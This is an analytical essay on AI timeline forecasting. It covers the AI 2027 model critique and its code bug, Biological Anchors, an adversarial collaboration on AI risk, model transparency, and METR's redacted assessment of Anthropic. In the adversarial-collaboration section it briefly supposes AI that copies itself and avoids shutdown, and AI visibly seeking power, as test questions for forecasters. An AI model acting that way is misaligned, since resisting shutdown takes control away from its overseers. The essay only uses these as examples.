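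The benchmark forecasts were generally good, but the revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. The accuracy on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 scored 24%, above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Later answers must have raised the final median, 40%, considerably.

Epoch divided the respondents into those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 and those who expected this later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a year of results, on questions chosen to track progress towards automated AI research, gave almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

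According to Epoch, people who agree about benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Lifland disagrees on this with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. If Erdil is right, benchmark scores can rise quickly for years while AI remains far from replacing workers, and a good score on next year's benchmarks is not evidence that AGI will arrive early.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider group over the following period and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most on his panel, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by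 the end of 2026, and the two had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

Todd's results favour models with early dates, but most of the misses have one cause, a faster trend that began in 2024 and continued, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. The ranking can also depend on the quantity being forecast. AI 2027 described an unusually fast future but still forecast too little revenue. It predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, though still within his confidence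 interval. Todd also graded his own forecasts alongside the others.

The superforecasters' results are a more direct warning about track records. They earned their title by forecasting world events over months, but they did worse on AI than specialists with no such record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the panel that Todd joined and the 2022 tournament described earlier, in which superforecasters expected training runs to cost far less than they soon did. Their skill at forecasting world events didn't carry over to a field in which a few quantities were growing severalfold each year.

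The evidence on longer periods is thin. Tetlock's finding that expert accuracy falls towards chance after about five years describes the average expert, and the later study with good scores at 25 years covered only slow-changing variables. Neither result shows whether the people or models that did best early were also the best later, which we would need to know to justify ranking AI models by their first two years.

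The closest thing to such a test in AI is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a five-year forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that its technical predictions mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that reason in written notes to themselves, then AI agents, and he expected the largest training run in 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Few other forecasts from 2021 are detailed enough to grade, and people remember this one partly because it went well. It is still some evidence that extending technical trends can work for five years, and the April and August versions of the AI Futures Model also depend on extending such trends.

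Nardo concludes that this record will help less from now on, because politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops. A model's main event may depend on them too. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no government slows AI down, so the project could be right about every technical quantity and still give the wrong year.

Predicting Anthropic's pace perfectly would still test only the first part of the forecast. The project's model treats the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything as more research of the same kind. Tadepalli notes that people who expect late dates usually dispute that step. They think it needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect however fast the research goes. METR measured how fast one company's AI is improving on well-specified tasks, so its result gives these people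 no reason to change their minds.

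## Adversarial review: the dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Reviewers can find mistakes in a model's code without waiting for new data. In June 2025, two months after AI 2027 came out, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of its timelines model. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario until its predictions failed, but decided to respond as the scenario kept spreading. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, and he and Kokotajlo answered it in a comment. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and the AI Futures Project published a much longer reply in December 2025.

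### Why the disputed curve reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, while Lifland thought it would need ten working years. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

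On their superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time for n doublings is

S = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying by 0.9 shifts every term one place along, so subtracting 0.9S from S leaves only the two ends, 0.1S = T − 0.9ⁿT. Therefore

S = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings finish within 10T. With T at 4.5 months, that is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

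Solving for n gives the horizon itself. If the horizon starts at H₀, then after t months

H = H₀ / (1 − t/10T)^6.6

where 6.6 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. At 45 months the formula divides by zero, and after that it gives complex numbers, which is what titotal got for 2030.

The starting horizon H₀ does not affect the date when the curve reaches infinity. The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach each forecaster's requirement. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and excludes any speed-up from AI doing research.

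| Growth and starting horizon | To 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | To 10 working years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, from 15 minutes | 29 | 37 |
| Superexponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 45 |
| Exponential, from 15 minutes | 45 | 73 |
| Exponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 234 |

An AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but on the model's superexponential curve it would become a superhuman coder less than a year and a half after the real AI does. When a Reddit user ran the model's own code with this starting point, the median date moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still mid-2026.

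The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the horizon should also change the doubling time. It thinks the next doubling is easier when AI is already more capable, so a much weaker AI would have a much longer doubling time. On that assumption, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and the whole curve would take more than 160 years.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. It also suggests that the model's fixed starting horizon, which titotal criticised because METR's measurement has wide error bars, had little effect on the forecast. If the true horizon in March 2025 was half as long, Jurkovic's date moves by under two months if the doubling time stays the same, and by five months if the modeller starts from an earlier point on the same curve.

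The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. With the same first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if the reduction is 5%, and after 22.5 months if it is 20%. The April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, with no reason given. Lifland added uncertainty about the figure in an update the next month, and the project's December 2025 model uses a median of 8%.

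### The case for superexponential growth

The April write-up gave several reasons to expect this kind of growth, and the project has since dropped or downgraded some of them. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and newer models were ready only one month before theirs, the time between finishing them was longer than the time between releasing them. The project removed the argument.

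Another reason given for superexponential growth was that time horizons had grown faster since 2024. titotal replied that a faster exponential or a one-off gain would look the same, and METR itself had mentioned a one-off gain. The project now agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence for superexponential growth.

The case for the curve rests mainly on the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite. titotal objects that the curve then requires absurd jumps. On the median settings, the horizon goes from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time. Even an AI working 30 times faster than a person would need 33 years to finish one thousand-year task, so it is hard to see what its developers could have learned in those five weeks.

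titotal and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about what a time horizon is. titotal treats a longer task as a harder task, so an infinite horizon would mean that AI can do infinitely hard things. The AI Futures Project defines the horizon by comparison with people, so an AI needs only to match them on tasks of every length to have an infinite horizon.

The project supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up 100 times. In the time an ordinary programmer gets for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and they can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is

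1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is above 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. So the sped-up programmers would have an infinite horizon at 80% success if ordinary ones had more than that chance of completing a task of any length. This makes an eventual infinite horizon plausible, but it doesn't show that the approach to it had begun by 2025.

The project's other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which doesn't carry over. titotal thinks the opposite could be true for language models, because they learn from worked examples, and far more of these exist for short tasks than for year-long ones.

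Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings of the time horizon would be before working out what his estimates implied. He expected growth to steepen mainly between horizons of weeks and months, which implied that the project's curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple. He thereby conceded the point that mattered most in 2025, because a 15-minute horizon is at the short end.

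Newer evidence gives more support to the general idea of superexponential progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that, at 50% success, progress is already well into the superexponential range for software tasks whose results AI can easily check. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. titotal's view that the curve had very little support now looks too strong for tasks of that kind. But the AI 2027 model also needed the curve to hold for research tasks with no easy check, and this evidence doesn't show that it does.

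### A bug that made AI slow down the past

With Lifland's settings, the model had AI speeding up research 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the superhuman coder. The code filled in the values between by multiplying, with x as the share of the progress already made:

speed-up in the code = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

titotal ran this backwards and got a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022. A value below 1 means that AI was holding researchers back before they had any use for it. It also made progress in early 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

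The authors found that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part of the speed-up above 1:

intended speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

| Share of the progress made | In the code | As intended |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Half | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| All | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two formulas agree at both endpoints, which may be why nobody noticed the error. Between the endpoints, the code greatly overestimated AI's contribution. Correcting the error made the median date in the time-horizon version nine months later.

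titotal had also plotted the model's time horizons backwards and found that the superexponential curve missed the historical data badly, while the exponential curve was only a loose fit. The bug caused much of this too. With the correction, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, because it hadn't run the check before publishing. It also gives little weight to the oldest data, on the reasonable ground that a two-second horizon for GPT-3 doesn't mean much.

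### A fitted curve that the simulation ignored

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated version of the model. It first estimates when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench by scoring 1.5, about what the best human would get. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems. The model then adds time for skills that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests.

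The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted saturation in 2026. titotal checked the code and found that the simulation never used this curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of saturation dates by judgement. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

The AI Futures Project conceded that the write-up was unclear and added a sentence saying that the forecasts were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. It denied misrepresenting anything, because the write-up listed the forecasters' ranges. titotal had at first said that it didn't, but withdrew the claim and apologised. The project also defended adjusting the forecasts by judgement, since Lifland thought the fitted curve left out too much uncertainty. Such adjustments are legitimate, but a reader who sees a chart of real scores beside a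 forecast will naturally assume that the scores produced the forecast.

titotal's complaint about the curve's ceiling turned out to be less important. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at around 2. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, it put the limit close to the current score of about 0.6, so AI would never reach 1.5. The authors answered that known solutions already scored 1, so a lower ceiling made no sense, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13. titotal was still right that the data couldn't determine the ceiling. The project removed RE-Bench from its next model.

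### The graph that didn't come from the model

AI 2027's website showed a superexponential curve through METR's data, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander pointed to new AI systems that fell on it. titotal noticed that the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and that no part of the code could have produced the curve. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

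Lifland confirmed that the curve was a rough illustration, and the authors apologised. He compared the curve with the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it lay at their edge. Months later, the project found another error, which titotal had missed. The drawing code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

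The AI 2027 forecasters point out that the false curve made their case look weaker. It was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so an AI system that landed on the curve was ahead of the model's forecast. That is true, but results that matched the curve couldn't confirm a prediction the model hadn't made, and the mix-up later made it hard to judge how well the forecast had done.

### Six futures from the same data

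titotal's last criticism is the hardest to answer. METR's chart had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. One was the superexponential curve, and the other let growth speed up more gently. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030, the superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon and the gentler one a horizon of a few months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for which data to trust:

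| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, oldest data ignored | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating growth | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
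| Growth that soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them. The authors said that they agreed with this section and that it would have suited their own blog, though they found the gentler accelerating curve less plausible than theirs. Agreeing has a cost, however. If arguments about which data to trust move the date from 2026 to never, then those arguments produce most of the forecast, and the simulation mainly works out their consequences.

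### How far the date moved

The authors accepted some of titotal's smaller criticisms and rejected others:

| titotal's criticism | Response |
|---|---|
| The "exponential" case is really faster than exponential, because AI speeds up research | Conceded as unclear, and reworded |
| One of the added delays assumes a doubling time that contradicts the simulation | "Might be true"; the next model dropped the separate delays |
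| The model has too many parameters for so few data | Rejected, because leaving out an important factor only moves the guesswork elsewhere |
| The stated uncertainty is too narrow | Partly accepted |
| The write-up barely explains or justifies the equations | Accepted, with a promise to do better in the next model |

Kokotajlo and Lifland first said that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, then edited the comment to say that it might. By December 2025, they had corrected the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few they had found themselves. The corrections moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The bug titotal found accounts for nine of those 27 months. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

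The forecasters concluded that 2027 remained a serious possibility, and a 30% chance supports that. But the review cut the probability of the model's best-known date almost in half, so the problems it found were serious. The replacement model that the AI Futures Project published at the end of the month gave even later dates, partly for reasons that titotal hadn't raised.

### Was it right to publish the least bad model?

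Kokotajlo and Lifland called their model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. They mainly argued that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school gives up a lot now for a benefit spread over several decades. If they ignore AI when making that decision because the forecasts are speculative, they are assuming that AI will change little for a long time. An explicit model at least lets others see where a date comes from and correct it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also said that building the model changed their minds and was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028.

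titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise. The complaint is that AI 2027 presented a rough model as rigorous research and that people made life decisions because of it. titotal advises choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors agree with that advice, but reply that a plan can't be robust if it ignores the possibility of early dates.

The argument that a rough number is better than none justifies publishing the model, but not the confidence that charts and simulations can give readers. The forecasters partly accepted this, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the write-up saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It was also debatable whether the model was the least bad one available. METR's plain exponential trend had far fewer adjustable numbers, and a modeller could combine it with several possible requirements without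 choosing a superexponential curve.

### Biological Anchors: attacks on the method

Critics of Cotra's Biological Anchors had mostly argued about whether the method could work at all. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues, through imagined debates with Hans Moravec and then Open Philanthropy, that the amount of computation in a brain is little guide to when AI will match it, because the first AI to do so may use computation in a completely different way. On this view, if that AI isn't a giant neural network, an estimate of how many training examples such a network needs is useless.

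Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that people always forecast powerful AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, and he suspected that the report's many adjustable parameters had allowed it to produce the date that people find psychologically comfortable.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disputes the pattern. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, thought a trend line through past forecasts would predict dates more than thirty years away, and his own median was forty years. He also praised Moravec's 1988 forecast, but his praise, like the AI Futures Project's later praise, assumes that current forecasts are right.

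Karnofsky's main defence of the model, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that it gives a soft upper limit on the date. He accepts most of the standard criticisms. The model assumes that developers will train one enormous AI by brute-force trial and error and that computing power is the only obstacle, and he believes neither. But he argues that if brute force becomes affordable by some year, developers will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then.

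Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060, and could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75%. He put it at two thirds by 2100. By 2036 he put it at at least 10%, and had little sympathy for estimates below that or above 50%.

Defending the model as an upper limit makes it easier to believe but harder to test. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, an upper limit of 2060 will have been correct, though of little use to anyone planning in 2021. Cotra made a stronger claim by treating her result as a rough central estimate. She recognised that it might be late for the reason Karnofsky gives, but thought other errors pushed the opposite way. A critic should therefore judge her report by the accuracy of its dates. Karnofsky also put the probability of arrival by 2036 at no more than 50%, and an upper limit on the arrival date can't support that claim.

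Jennifer Lin's *Biological Anchors external review* (2022) questioned whether the AI designs of that time would scale up to human-level ability. It also disputed that Cotra's highest estimate, based on all the computation in evolutionary history, is an upper limit. The estimate is a limit only if developers could use that much computation to search for a working design. They would need a collection of possible designs that contains a successful one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a collection. The review won a prize in a contest for criticism of the effective altruism movement, to which Open Philanthropy belonged.

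Lin's objection is logically strong, but it concerns an estimate with only 10% of the weight. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that the disputes over the biological estimates had mattered little and that the new approach to AI that Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late. He had argued that either current methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones, and the first seems to be happening.

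Few critics noticed Cotra's serious error about algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned the subject only briefly, in a critique mainly about the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, did better, guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

Reviewers were still finding faults in Cotra's forecast six years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays reader David Schneider-Joseph's criticism of her estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with AI algorithms in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer for a different year.

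### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

titotal and Yudkowsky chose their own targets and wrote alone. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree on a procedure and work through it together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023. It concerned the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable collapse, by 2100.

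The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field) and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
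| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants said that the small changes in their forecasts had nothing to do with the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts moved so little either, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how long it would then take to develop AI far better than people in every field, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the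 world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct.

The organisers also asked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. Nobody can expect their own opinion to move in a known direction, so a question will narrow the gap between two sides on average only if they expect different answers to it.

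Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic are estimating the risk of catastrophe, and both will revise their estimates once they learn whether safety testers have found that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned person thinks this finding has a 60% chance, and would put the risk at 25% if it happens and 12.5% if it doesn't, which averages to 20%. The sceptic thinks it has a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 1% if it happens and 0.02% if it doesn't, which averages to about 0.12%. If the concerned person's 60% is right, the sceptic's estimate will rise to about 0.6% on average, and the gap of about 20 points will hardly change. If the sceptic's 10% is right, the concerned person's estimate will fall to about 14% on average. If both had given the finding a 30% chance, the expected gap wouldn't change at all.

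A question of this type, about whether METR or a similar group would find such capabilities, was among the best the real participants produced. One of their top questions was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about research on making AI safe. Questions about economic growth and many AI abilities, which dominate public debate, were of little use to either side.

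This small movement seems normal for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the projects usually ended with a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The survey covered only completed projects, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

The method could still identify which measurements the makers of two rival AI forecasting models expect to come out differently. But the 2023 project studied risk, and the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a similar exercise would bring together forecasters who expect powerful AI in 2028 and those who expect it in 2045.

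### Who reviews whom

titotal found the research speed-up bug by running the model backwards, a check that needs no special knowledge of AI. By the scenario makers' count, hundreds of people had reviewed AI 2027 before publication, and the bug had survived all of them. Reviewers are much less reliable at judging which uncertain number will turn out wrong. Most critics of Biological Anchors missed the one that did, even though Cotra had pointed to it.

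titotal's critique also concentrated on the time-horizon curve and didn't raise the old model's other large fault, the missing diminishing returns to software research. A long list of corrected faults therefore doesn't mean that few remain.

Reviewers can also push a model in one direction. Suppose a model has five errors that each make its date a year too early and five that each make it a year too late, so the date happens to be right. A critic who doubts early dates will look hardest at the assumptions that produce them. If the critic finds three of the early errors and none of the late ones, the corrected model will be three years too late, although every correction was valid. Something like this may have happened to the AI 2027 model, since METR's November 2026 estimate was closer to the uncorrected version. The remedy is to keep the corrections and give someone who doubts late dates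 an equal chance to find errors.

Which models get reviewed depends largely on their popularity. titotal examined AI 2027 because it had gone viral. A reader later asked for a similar review of the December 2025 model, having set it to exponential growth and got an Automated Coder only in 2042. titotal wasn't keen to repeat the work, although the disputed parameter was still in the model. GATE and Davidson's model have never had as large a public audience, and a model with fewer known bugs may have had fewer people reading its code.

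Organisers have a similar influence when they choose reviewers. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $150,000 for its project, and Open Philanthropy staff also referred some of the concerned experts. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, whose record on AI has been poor so far. Because the study deliberately recruited two groups that disagreed widely, the gap between them does not show how opinion is distributed among everyone who knows the subject.

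A fairer comparison would give the same reviewers equal time on each competing model, and the reviewers would include people who expect early dates and people who expect late ones. They would record how far each fault moves the forecast date and in which direction. When one model gets a 300-line code audit and its rivals get a few blog comments, the number of faults found mostly reflects how closely people looked.

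## Transparency: whether outsiders can rerun and change a model

titotal could run the AI 2027 model backwards and find its bug only because the forecasters had published the code. Critics who had seen just the essay and its charts would have had to argue about the shape of the curve, and the bug might still be there. What a modeller publishes determines which of the earlier tests anyone else can carry out.

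### Reasoning, parameters, code and data

| What the modeller publishes | What outsiders can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Dispute the assumptions and check the stated probabilities for coherence | Yudkowsky's attack on using the brain as a yardstick |
| Parameters and equations | Change a value and recalculate the date | Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model |
| Code | Find places where the program departs from the write-up | titotal's discovery that the simulation ignored a fitted curve |
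| Data | Estimate the parameters again and see which observations the modeller left out | titotal's six curves through METR's results |

An outsider who has the parameters and equations can also rebuild the model from scratch. If the rebuilt version gives a different date, somebody has made a mistake, but it is hard to tell who without the original code.

Access to a model's data helps outsiders check only the parameters that were estimated from those data. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The only evidence for those guesses is the published reasoning.

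A modeller can also publish the code but keep the data secret. Outsiders could then reproduce the forecast date exactly and still not know whether the measurements behind it were right.

### Sixty-seven economics papers

In *Is Economics Research Replicable?* (2015), the macroeconomists Chang and Li measured how often outsiders can reproduce published results. They took 67 papers from 13 well-regarded journals and tried to reproduce each paper's key qualitative result with that paper's own data and code. The papers were empirical and published between 2008 and 2013, according to a World Bank blog post. Chang and Li fixed their plan before starting so that they couldn't adjust their definition of success along the way.

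| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reproduced from the files alone | 22 |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 7 |
| No data and code files | 21 |
| Confidential data | 6 |
| Software that Chang and Li didn't have | 2 |
| Files available, but the result didn't come out | 9 |

The success rate is 33% with the files alone and 43% with help from the authors. It rises to 49% (29 of 59) without the papers that had confidential data or unavailable software, and the economist Kling quotes this figure in *Poor Replication in Economics*. Among the 38 papers with files that Chang and Li could run, the rate is 76%. The title of the 2015 version ended with "Usually Not", which the published version softened to "Often Not".

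*Economics research considered unreplicable* (Boing Boing, 2015) quotes a passage in which missing files were the most common cause of failure, behind 21 of the 38 unsuccessful attempts. Rules requiring files seem to help a lot. Chang and Li obtained files for 29 of the 35 papers (83%) whose journals required them, and for 42% of the rest. The *American Economic Review* has had a strict rule since 2004. According to Chang and Li, its editor at the time, Ben Bernanke, tightened the policy after two economists failed to replicate several of the journal's articles.

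A successful replication shows only that the result follows from the shared code and data. The AI 2027 model would have passed easily, because its code produced the published dates even though it contained a bug. Chang and Li also required only the same qualitative result, which is easier than matching every number. A similar test for an AI forecasting model might accept any date before 2035 when the published date was 2031.

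### How the Warwick Bureau compared models

Comparing several models requires someone to collect them, learn to run them and put them through the same experiments, even when each model's files are available. Britain paid for this work for sixteen years. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds academic research, set up the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick in September 1983. The Bureau's purpose, according to its *Newsletter 39* (1999), was to compare the existing models of the British economy and to make the models, and the forecasts and policy analysis based on them, more open and easier to understand.

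Modelling teams regularly deposited the current versions of their models and databases at the Bureau, according to the University of Warwick, and the staff ran them side by side. *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy* (Fisher, Tanna and colleagues, 1989) put five models deposited in late 1988 through six standard policy simulations. It traced the differences in the results to how each model handled exchange rates, imports, consumption and price adjustment, so readers could see which equations to dispute.

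To compare the models fairly, the Bureau had to impose common policy rules. Extra government spending raises output less if interest rates go up in response. If one team assumes that rates rise and another holds them fixed, their models will disagree even if all the other equations are the same. In a later comparison of five models, Church, Sault and colleagues (2000) had income tax adjust to keep public finances sound and interest rates adjust to keep inflation low in every model, so the remaining differences came from the models themselves.

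The Bureau closed on 30 September 1999 because its funding ran out. A consortium of the ESRC, the Treasury and the Bank of England had funded it in four-year phases. The University of Warwick reports that this support declined over four phases until the programme ended, when the ESRC started a new one, Understanding the Evolving Macroeconomy. Economists may also have lost interest in the kind of model the Bureau studied. The Bank of England's *Economic models and policy making* covers this history under a heading about the "rise and fall" of large macroeconometric models.

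The Bank of England's account also explains why such a body was possible in Britain. The ESRC, which wanted the models compared, played a central role in funding academic modelling, and its funding gave competing public models an unusually prominent place in the policy debate. The philanthropic funders behind much AI forecasting work could similarly require grantees to deposit their models.

### What the AI models make public

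The main AI forecasting models have been more open than the average paper in Chang and Li's sample. The AI Futures Project runs its model on a public website that explains each part. Visitors can replace any guess they disagree with and switch the time-horizon trend from superexponential to exponential or slower growth. Lifland also published a list of the adjustments he considered making to the model's output. Epoch AI hosts interactive versions of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, where visitors can change the parameters.

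Outsiders have used this access. Crox did so with Davidson's model, and a reader set the AI Futures Model to exponential growth. For GATE, the main example is the AI Futures Project quoting the date that the median parameters give.

None of these is an independent reproduction, because in each case the outsider changed some numbers and reran the original program, so any mistake in that program would have affected the new date too. An independent reproduction would mean writing a new program from the published equations and checking that it gives the same dates. This would probably expose a bug like the one in AI 2027, because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried this for Cotra's or Davidson's model, and there seems to be no published attempt for GATE or the AI Futures Model. Kwa's simplified model comes closest,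 since Kwa wrote it from scratch, but it uses different equations, so similar dates can't confirm that the original code is right.

AI forecasting also lacks an archive of past model versions. The Bureau compared successive versions of each model, so economists could see how a model had changed and which version had produced which result. The AI Futures Project changed its parameters in April 2026 and its method in August. Anyone scoring the August forecast in 2028 will need the August version and settings. A similar problem arose in the February grading of AI 2027, where the result for time horizons depended on whether the grader used the curve on the website or one taken from the model.

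### METR's redacted evidence

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project filtered the runs of its open model using METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't check that estimate because most of the evidence behind it is secret.

According to Lorica, METR's staff saw internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists separate metrics for different stages of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform. The staff didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

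Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they usually know about a company's internal data.

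According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help rival companies develop AI faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's assessment, argues more generally that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's alternative is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

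A committee of the British Parliament asked for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but said this didn't rule out sharing a confidential copy, which he asked for by 11 December.

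Byrne's argument is stronger. If the redacted pages explain how Anthropic speeds up its research, publishing them could help rivals do the same, and people who worry about a race between AI companies shouldn't want that. But a second team of evaluators could review the same evidence under the same secrecy without rivals learning anything.

A second review would be useful even to readers who trust METR completely. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. On the earlier rough figures, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the speed-up has a 37% chance of being real. Suppose a second team would catch a mistaken estimate half the time. Finding no mistake would then raise the chance to 54%, and finding one would lower it to zero. Either result would change a forecast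 that relies on METR's estimate.

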